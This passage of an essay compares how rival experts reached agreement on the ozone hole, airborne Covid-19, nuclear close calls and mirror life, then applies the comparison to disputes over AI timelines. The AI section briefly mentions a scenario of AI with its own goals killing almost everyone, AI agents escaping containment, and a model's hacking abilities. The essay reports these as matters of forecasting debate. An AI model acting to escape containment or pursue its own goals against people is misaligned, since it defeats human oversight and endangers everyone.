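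Some philosophers would give survival no weight because nobody could have observed the alternative. Others object that an improbable escape remains evidence even when only survivors can notice it. In the model, ignoring survival changes the ratio for ten near misses from 54 to 1 to about 147 to 1, a much smaller change than reclassifying eight incidents produces. A real nuclear war might also leave many survivors, which would weaken this selection bias.

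### What near misses do to caution

Near misses can also change the risk by changing how people behave afterwards. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and well above one whose mission had failed. In another experiment, participants operated an imaginary Mars rover. Those who knew it had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive it into the next one, even though the stated odds of damage were the same.

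Their later experiments with Matthew Cronin showed that the effect reverses when people see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened. A government that reports a false alarm as proof of good safeguards may therefore encourage complacency, even if its report is accurate. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 of a "complacency" about false alerts "that disturbs me".

The experiments involved students, members of the public and some space industry workers, none of whom commanded nuclear weapons. There is less evidence about leaders. According to Jones and colleagues, President Reagan called the signs of Soviet alarm "really scary" after reading a CIA memo in June 1984. But his former national security adviser Robert McFarlane recalled in 1988 that Reagan had seen the Soviet fear as either paranoia or pretence, and denied that it had changed Reagan's policy. Reagan's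 diary is better evidence than a recollection five years later. A week after Able Archer ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. He did not mention the exercise, so the entry does not show that it prompted the remark.

### Repairs that both camps could accept

Close calls have led to some agreement on action. In 1963, after the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. In 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects on their warning systems. In 1988 they agreed to give notice of long-range missile tests. After the Thule crash, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. After the 1979 false alarm, NORAD built a separate centre for testing software, and it did not send up fighters, as it had in 1979, when more false alarms occurred in June 1980.

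Both camps can support measures such as launch notices and shared warning data without changing their views of how close the world came to war. Experts who think the system is fragile will want these measures urgently, while those who think it is robust can accept them as inexpensive maintenance. The measures can still fail. Norway gave notice of a rocket launch in 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. In 1998 the American and Russian presidents agreed to share warning data, and their governments later planned a joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

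Even modest cooperation was difficult when one government took a question about safety as an accusation. After the 1979 alarm, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable".

The camps have not agreed on steps with larger drawbacks, above all on whether to take land-based missiles off high alert so that nobody can launch them within minutes. Blair argued that a false warning is most dangerous when missiles are ready to launch. Those who trust the safeguards think the change would remove little danger, and worry that an enemy could destroy the missiles during the hours needed to prepare them.

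## What the cases that produced agreement had in common

The nuclear camps accepted hotlines and launch notices while still disagreeing about how close the world had come to war. Governments also limited CFCs before scientists knew what had caused the ozone hole, but the scientists agreed on the cause six months later. The table compares the four disputes, though for Covid-19 it covers only airborne spread, the question that took longest to settle.

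| | Ozone hole | Airborne Covid-19 | Gain-of-function research | Nuclear close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurements | Yes, from the ground, balloons and satellites | Several, but crowding affected many of them | Few; both risk estimates used the same accident records | Few; key Soviet files remain closed |
| Rival predictions stated beforehand | Yes, before the 1987 flights | No | No | No |
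| Discriminating measurement | Gases inside the hole, 1987 | Sequenced infections in hotels and hospitals, 2020–21 | None | None |
| Shared standard of proof | Yes | Not at first | No | No |
| Assessor that both camps trusted | A panel with members from each camp | None before the WHO's consultation for its 2024 report | No; both camps criticised the official study | No |
| Affordable remedy for the losing side | Mostly; CFCs were about 2% of DuPont's revenue | Ventilation yes, respirators no | Safer methods yes, a ban no | Launch notices yes, lower alert no |
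| Agreement on the sign | 1985 | 2020 | 2014 | On the false alarms, not on the 1983 war scare |
| Agreement on the cause | 1988 | Most specialists, from 2021 | No: human error anywhere, or lapses at one agency? | No: luck, or sound safeguards? |
| Agreement on action | Limits in 1987, phase-out in 1990 | On ventilation, not on respirators | Partly, on safer methods | On hotlines and notices, 1963–88 |

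### Which conditions mattered

None of the six conditions is both necessary and sufficient for every kind of agreement. Such a condition would be present in every case where experts agreed and absent from every case where they did not.

Independent measurements mainly help experts agree that a warning sign is real, rather than on what caused it. In 1985, measurements from three kinds of instrument ended doubts about the ozone hole, but scientists argued about its cause for more than two years afterwards. Such measurements are not always necessary. Experts accept that NORAD's screens showed a false attack in 1979, although nearly all the evidence comes from the American military. The military was admitting an embarrassing mistake, and people tend to believe such admissions.

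A measurement that can distinguish between the rival explanations comes closest to being necessary for agreement on the cause. The ozone and Covid-19 disputes each had one, while the other two disputes had none and are still open. But such a measurement does not guarantee agreement, because satellite data from 1996 that pointed to CFCs rather than volcanoes did little to persuade the ozone treaty's remaining critics.

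Those critics, unlike the meteorologists, had not committed themselves to any prediction. But stating rival predictions beforehand was not necessary for agreement, since some defenders of droplet transmission changed their minds without doing so. It does seem to speed agreement once the data arrive. In the ozone case, members of the losing camp signed the panel's conclusion within six months of the flights.

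A shared standard of proof helps experts agree only if someone can obtain the proof. Specialists knew what would show that Covid-19 spread between people, and they agreed within days of seeing it. Experts on the origin of the virus would probably accept laboratory records or samples from infected animals as decisive, but nobody has been able to get them.

Trusted assessors have the weakest record at producing agreement. The official assessment of gain-of-function research seems to have brought the camps no closer on the risk. Doctors with no special mandate settled much of the argument about Covid-19 infections without symptoms by testing residents of one nursing home. The ozone panel succeeded because it had a decisive set of measurements to assess.

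### Readable signs and cheap action

An affordable remedy mainly affects agreement on action, so it is easy to confuse with the conditions that make a sign readable. The ozone dispute had both, but other disputes had only one or neither. Specialists still disagree about respirators, which are expensive, even though airborne spread became readable. In the nuclear dispute, both camps could support launch notices, which cost little, without the close calls ever becoming readable. Proposals to take missiles off high alert had neither advantage and made no progress. Cost can also make a sign harder to read, as it did while hospitals had to supply respirators for any disease described as "airborne".

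### Four theories

The political scientist Peter Haas emphasises epistemic communities, which his *Introduction* to a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* defines as networks of recognised professionals who share values, beliefs about causes, tests of valid knowledge and a policy project. When a problem is so technical that governments cannot tell where their own interests lie, they ask such people for advice and delegate responsibility to them, and the community's ideas become policy. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas 1992) applies the theory to ozone and argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials informed governments and manufacturers and influenced the timing of the rules.

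Haas's theory explains how experts who agree influence governments, but not how rival experts come to agree. During the pandemic, infection-control specialists and aerosol scientists each resembled an epistemic community. The infection-control specialists had more influence over hospital guidance and were wrong about droplets, so the kind of influence Haas describes can preserve errors as well as spread discoveries.

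Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) gives companies a larger role, because the ozone problem could be solved mainly with technology. This supports the idea that an affordable remedy matters. But DuPont had resumed its research on substitutes only in 1986, so in 1987 the remedy was not yet a product, though there was reasonable hope of one.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, offers a theory of policy change that does not require experts to agree. According to a summary in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, policy changes when a problem becomes undeniable, a workable solution exists and the politics are favourable at the same time. Such moments are brief, so the outcome depends heavily on people who have a proposal ready. This describes the Montreal Protocol well. It also describes the American prohibition on risky virus research, which followed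 a change of government rather than new evidence about the risk. Because the theory fits both cases, we can't use it to tell whether a policy rests on a shared reading of the evidence.

Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts that research settles political controversies at all. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argues that nature is so complicated that every side can find sound facts that suit its values, which he calls an "excess of objectivity". For example, oceanographers wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, but biologists feared the sound would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to proceed, while the biologists thought it vindicated them.

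Another of his examples, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, supports a less gloomy conclusion. For over a decade, studies for the US Department of Energy suggested that water seeped through the mountain, a proposed site for nuclear waste, at only 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department dug a tunnel and found traces of early nuclear weapons tests 300 metres down, so some water had evidently travelled that far in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the rate at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the tunnel finding gave inconsistent results. Sarewitz treats the case as research that increased uncertainty, but the wider range was an improvement on a narrow one that was wrong. The earlier range was narrow partly because an agency that wanted the site had sponsored the work.

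Sarewitz attributes the ozone treaty to science, diplomacy and technology that happened to reinforce one another. He may be right about the treaty, but more measurement did end the scientists' dispute about the ozone hole. Chemists and meteorologists disagreed about what was happening in the atmosphere, and neither answer threatened their values. The assessment of gain-of-function research fits his argument much better, because the camps also disagreed about the value of knowledge and which risks are acceptable.

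His remedy is to argue about values openly and let politics decide. Courts ended the dispute over the 2000 American presidential election in 36 days, although no one had established the true vote count. Such a procedure can produce a decision that people accept without making them agree on what the evidence shows.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The Option Space proposes five conditions under which a warning shot is likely to lead to an international agreement: a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, countries' political incentives align, and a solution is available. Its best evidence comes from two reactor accidents.

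On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. After a presidential commission reported, regulators reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other governments studied the lessons but did not seek a treaty. The accident may get too much credit even for its effects in the United States, because, as AI Impacts notes, safety rules there were already tightening and utilities had already cancelled many planned plants.

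On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the material two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted to an accident. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency could draft the conventions quickly because it had the expertise and already had members from both Cold War blocs.

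To negotiate the two conventions, governments needed to know only where the fallout had come from. They did not have to agree about the safety of nuclear power, or even about why the reactor had exploded. The IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted a Soviet account that blamed the operators in 1986, but in 1992 they shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design. Chernobyl therefore resembles the nuclear launch notices more than the 1987 ozone flights, since governments agreed on the warning sign and on inexpensive measures but left the cause for later.

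The five conditions fit other cases less well. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol before the cause of the ozone hole was clear. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025 even though countries still dispute the origin of Covid-19. However, that agreement took more than three years, has no enforcement powers, and does not include the United States. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international plan. This weaker response is consistent with the theory, because Fukushima's harm was more local. But the conventions on accident notification and assistance already existed, so governments had less left to agree on.

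### Mirror life: a warning without an accident

In December 2024, 38 researchers warned against creating mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist and which some of them had hoped eventually to build. Living things make their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" building blocks and their DNA from "right-handed" ones. Mirror bacteria would be made from mirror images of these molecules, some of which chemists can already produce.

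The idea of making mirror bacteria had respectable backing. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met and chose it as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article by the journalist Stephen Ornes. The foundation awarded two grants for mirror cells that year, together worth nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Ornes reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biosecurity questions, including the risks of mirror life.

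Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the danger step by step. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. Some common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so mirror versions could probably feed outside the laboratory. The researchers could not rule out lethal infections across many species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

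Most of the group had been sceptical at first. Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two members, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create mirror life. Two others wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating it had stopped. Nearly 100 people signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025.

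The argument was persuasive partly because it started from biology that its opponents already accepted. For example, experiments had shown that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Accepting the argument also meant giving up very little, because chemists can make mirror molecules for drugs without mirror bacteria. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, gave countries a strategic advantage, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. The conversions are weaker evidence than they seem, because sceptics who remained unconvinced would not have signed the paper.

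Some scientists remained unconvinced. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and unlikely to survive well (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). A scientist named Perrin objected that the analysis included too little about how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). The biochemist Sven Klussmann warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

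At a workshop in September 2025, participants said that significant evidence about the threat was missing and that experts' risk assessments differed widely. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records their views but does not present them as a consensus. The organisation that requested the workshop was founded to promote discussion of these risks and had several of the paper's authors as advisers.

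The experts therefore agree much more about what to do than about how large the danger is. Ellington, for example, doubted that mirror bacteria would thrive, yet at the workshop he suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Ribosomes build proteins in cells, and a mirror version might be a step towards an organism that could copy itself.

Official bodies have mostly supported the warning, some more strongly than others. In *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), WHO accepts that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would bring few benefits. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on potential misuse. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding. According to BBC Science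 Focus, the UN's scientific advisers concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls for work on laws and treaties to begin now because it takes so long.

The harder argument is about where research should stop. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Ting Zhu, a prominent maker of mirror molecules, called for efforts to bridge "divergent views". A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for medicine, so giving it up would sacrifice far more potential benefit than giving up mirror bacteria.

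Other warnings that came before any accident had mixed results. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes a 1974 moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Biologists observed it although they disagreed about the danger. A conference replaced it with guidelines in 1975, which officials gradually relaxed as the experiments proved mostly safe. Researchers who search for extraterrestrial life have argued since about 2005 over whether sending messages into space might attract hostile aliens, and have never agreed on rules. The biologists' pause was short, and later experiments could show whether they had been too careful, but the researchers debating messages to aliens have no similar way to test their fears.

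### Limits of the comparison

Four disputes are too few to establish which of six conditions mattered. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and four disputes can cover at most four of them. The ozone dispute had nearly every advantage, so we cannot tell from it alone which one was decisive.

These cases are also famous, and choosing cases by fame biases the sample. AI Impacts' catalogue lists events that activists used to argue for new policies. Such a list will tend to miss alarms that experts checked and rightly dismissed, and disputes that ended quietly. The Option Space chose its cases partly because people often cite them in debates about AI, and it describes its five conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

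Hindsight also affects the entries in the table. Knowing that chemists and meteorologists ended up agreeing makes it easy to say that they shared a standard of proof. If the aircraft had brought back ambiguous nitrous oxide readings, the two groups might have argued for years about what the readings proved, and historians might now describe their standards as incompatible.

Mirror life is a fairer test because its outcome is still open. If researchers gave up mirror bacteria mainly because they had little to lose, their agreement should weaken when the proposed limits extend to mirror ribosomes. If the immunology persuaded them, their agreement should depend more on new evidence about immunity. Participants at the 2025 workshop suggested testing agreed mirror components in animals, which could show whether immune responses are as weak as assumed in the warning.

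## How opposing AI camps explain the same evidence

Researchers on mirror life can name an experiment that would test their warning, but two well-known camps on the future of artificial intelligence have found it much harder to name a comparable test. At a July 2025 workshop, members of both camps looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and were surprised to find none, although they disagree wildly about what will happen after that.

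### Two views of the coming decade

Each camp published its view in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. Lifland explains it in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI speeds up progress in AI software by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026 and comes close to automating all programming a year later. Each generation of AI helps build a better one, and within about a year of automated programming this produces superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030.

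*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but slow. They argue that before a new model changes the world, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast change can happen. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous costs. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could not remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside the AI.

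People disagree in the same way about how fast AI is being adopted now. Those who think the world is adopting it at record speed point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They add that each side seems to become more certain of its interpretation as more evidence comes out.

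Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Evidence could prove these predictions wrong, but their terms make that somewhat harder. The people in the comparison may use simple automated tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect advances in AI to improve human abilities too, which would keep raising the standard AI has to beat.

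### Four models of automated research

At a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), people from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups discussed what will happen as AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that participants repeatedly talked past each other because they had different models of this process in mind.

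| Model | What AI takes over | Pace of progress | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | An ever larger share, including tasks that resisted at first | Perhaps 20% faster at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as fast | Falls towards zero |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | An ever larger share | Each advance gives too little help with the next, so abilities level off early | Shrinks |
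| Amdahl's law | Some tasks, but never others | Limited by the remaining tasks | Closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Many tasks, but progress keeps requiring new kinds of work | Possibly very fast | Central |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science about how much a system speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can take over 80 days' worth of the work. If AI does its share ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. Even an infinitely fast AI could only cut the project to 20 days, a fivefold speedup, unless it also learned to do the remaining work.

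The models differ enormously in the long run but can look identical at the start. The explosion begins with a 20% speed-up, but Amdahl's law gives the same speed-up if AI instantly completes one-sixth of the work and never learns to do more. Measuring the speed-up at that stage would give a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The mouse and the keyboard

At the time of the workshop, the best AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress can take this as a sign that the models lack general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame the software connecting the models to the computer and predict that performance will quickly catch up once engineers improve that software.

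The first person therefore counts such clumsiness as evidence that AI is heading for a plateau. The second considers it almost no evidence either way, because poor software would hamper any model.

The two camps disagree about whether poor software explains the model's bad results, an auxiliary assumption that engineers could test by giving the same model better software and changing nothing else. But the camps would have to agree beforehand on how good the software must be. Otherwise, if the model still did badly, the optimist about AI's abilities could ask for better software again. If it did well, the sceptic could say that using a computer had never been the main obstacle.

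Toner and colleagues describe the same problem in reverse. People who expect fast progress point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. Their opponents answer that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner. The lack of an obstacle so far may mean that none exists or that AI has not reached it yet.

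Toner and colleagues concluded that both camps rely on assumptions that let them treat contrary evidence as a temporary departure from the course they expect. New data may therefore fail to settle the dispute. This conclusion is based on how people argued at one short meeting, so it doesn't rule out that some evidence could change their minds. The participants still thought better data was worth collecting. They also broadly agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for it.

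### What both camps expected

After the workshop, Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had attended, brought the camps together to write down what they agreed on. He drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until it represented their views.

All of them thought AI would soon "saturate" most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, by matching or beating human experts on every task. They thought this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

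Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks are poor measures of real work, so an AI system could get superhuman scores on a programming test without being able to replace programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also see a gap between test scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They consider some benchmarks important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research, such as RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills.

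Benchmark saturation would therefore be little evidence for either camp over the other. If one camp thought it 90% likely by 2028 and the other 85%, seeing it happen by then would shift the odds toward the first camp's view by only about 6%. Failure at everyday tasks would be equally uninformative, because none of the authors would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

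The two sides agreed that it would matter if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. But that outcome would come too late to serve as a warning.

The AI camps found it easier to agree on action, as the nuclear camps did over hotlines. They all want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also all think that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

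### The promised metrics

The essay ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show which future was coming, and said that joint work on them had already begun. By early December 2026, no joint set of metrics seems to have appeared.

The closest substitute comes mainly from one side. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), by Kapoor, Narayanan and 16 others, proposes trying AI agents on long tasks in real settings. The group includes Toner and another organiser of the CSET workshop, but none of the *AI 2027* authors. Kapoor and colleagues report that in the first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in.

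*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a later study from the same project, addressed the dispute more directly. Researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet published, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers. Among other problems, the agents misjudged what counts as publishable and failed to abandon dead ends.

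Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the question themselves. But the task tests the abilities the explosion depends on, such as choosing what to try next.

In the comments on AI as Normal Technology, a reader soon revived the argument about the mouse and keyboard, objecting that many of the failures might come from OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, rather than from the model. A commenter, apparently one of the researchers, replied that they had repeated the test with a different model in different software and seen many of the same failures. That makes the objection less likely to be right, though a critic could still blame both sets of software.

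AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* promises to repeat these tests regularly, so a clear success would be visible. But it also says that if agents overcome their present limits, other bottlenecks may slow progress, including unrecognised ones. This may be true, but a camp that can appeal to unknown bottlenecks can explain away any success.

### The proofs of November 2026

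Events have already tested one forecast in the joint essay, that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to "independently discover new science".

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, a claim about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, had been open since 1859. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) puts the AI's explanation of the proof at more than 250,000 pages. That is too long for anyone to check by reading, but the program Lean can check a proof line by line, and the mathematicians who maintain Lean's library confirmed that this one is correct. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports another breakthrough from the same ten days, near-simultaneous proofs that two major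 classes of algebraic problem differ (VP ≠ VNP). This means some polynomials that are easy to define cannot be calculated efficiently.

Few people had expected the Riemann proof so soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that users of the forecasting site Metaculus were still predicting a proof in the 2040s as late as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. A sceptical article from August, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), had cited Claude's earlier attempt on the problem among results that showed both AI's power and its limits.

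Whether the joint forecast has failed depends on how "independently" and "science" are interpreted. The proof may not count as independent work because Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and steered the work towards a promising setting, although after that, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It may not count as science because mathematics needs no experiments. Toner and colleagues describe the need to learn from one experiment before designing the next as a possible limit on AI in other fields, and a proof doesn't test that limit.

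Either word could make the forecast correct, but only on a narrow reading that few people would have adopted in 2025. An AI system did much of the work on the most famous problem in mathematics more than two years before the date in the essay, so the forecast was at least far too cautious in spirit.

Because both camps had made the prediction, its failure doesn't automatically favour either. An event can surprise everyone and still have a likelihood ratio near 1. The proofs probably favour the *AI 2027* camp somewhat, since it had agreed "only barely" that AI would develop so slowly before 2029.

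Neither camp seems to have published its own reading of the proofs by early December. The *AI 2027* team last updated its forecasts ten days before Alpöge's announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not count against their view, because it predicts slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly. For the same reason, they rejected the claim, made by many people, that GPT-5's disappointing release supported their view.

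This position is consistent, since it assigns success and disappointment the same likelihood ratio of 1. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even the most sceptical colleagues would have named certain signs that it was time to panic, such as AI agents escaping containment or solving the most famous open problems in mathematics. Aaronson writes that now that such things have happened, sceptics say nobody ever denied they were possible and name a new feat that would convince them. This complaint does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who did not change their criteria in this way. However, their position also means that no advance in mathematics, however large, can test their central claim.

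Other writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, called it the sign that people had most often named in advance. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight and understanding, and that this one does not. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but their objection is hardly reassuring about risk, because a system that solves problems in ways nobody understands would be harder to control.

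Yudkowsky and *AI as Normal Technology* agree that AI does best on work with a clear test of success, and Lean provides one of the clearest. They disagree about how much of AI research has such a test, a question both camps could investigate. A computer can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, but it cannot easily judge whether a research question was worth asking. The two rejected papers suggest that this kind of judgment still mattered in the summer of 2026.

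### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in the model's ability to hack, the company restricted it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software before others had anything similar. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding them.

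The review brings the camps closer to agreement on the warning sign, but each can still cite it in support of its own view. Worried experts can argue that defenders had seven months less to prepare than they expected, while sceptics can argue that the trend would have produced the same ability by the end of the year anyway, so the model changed little in the long run. The distinction between finding and exploiting flaws also matters, because defenders can repair a flaw once someone finds it, whereas the ability to exploit flaws is mainly useful to attackers.

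There is little direct evidence of how the two camps interpreted Mythos Preview's hacking. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August that their forecasts had become only slightly earlier. The forecasts would probably have shifted more if they had considered the hacking a major sign. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives society many chances to intervene. Their framework suggests an emphasis on Anthropic's decision to limit access, which was an intervention of this kind. But an attacker who stole the model would not have to wait for organisations to adapt.

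For some forecasters, the model's hacking mattered less than its possible effect on productivity. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an analysis whose author promises, in its title, to shorten their timelines radically if Mythos really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. This commitment is more useful than a general statement of concern because it specifies what to measure and what level would change the forecast.

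### A measured acceleration

In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

The *AI 2027* team changed its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, which puts the world five months ahead of the original scenario. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. This means AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than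 do without it. The whole team now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the joint essay, they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revisions in both directions show that the camp is responding to evidence, but they concern when an intelligence explosion will come and don't change the assumption that automated research will produce one.

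The economist Karthik Tadepalli objects to that assumption in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), although he had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article. Those findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower change usually doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at everything, because other fields require data that companies do not yet have. Tadepalli thinks METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds, because METR did not measure anything relevant to this step. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments drove part of the acceleration.

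Some people who were worried about AI did not think the report justified such a large shift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people were reacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

The report should probably shift Narayanan and Kapoor's views a little. They acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, and AI that speeds up AI research is a step in that direction. But the report is far from a decisive test of their views, because they expect obstacles outside the laboratory even if AI does achieve recursive self-improvement. It may not become clear whether those obstacles hold until a company has automated its research, and Lifland and colleagues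 think that companies are not on track to make such AI safe.

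## Testing in advance whether a sign would move both camps

The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for evidence about AI risk that would arrive before a company automates its research. In 2023 it brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked them to name events before 2030 that would change their minds, and to estimate by how much.

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence should change each side's mind. Often a neutral umpire makes sure each side describes the other's view fairly.

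### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already run a larger forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not had time to absorb the arguments.

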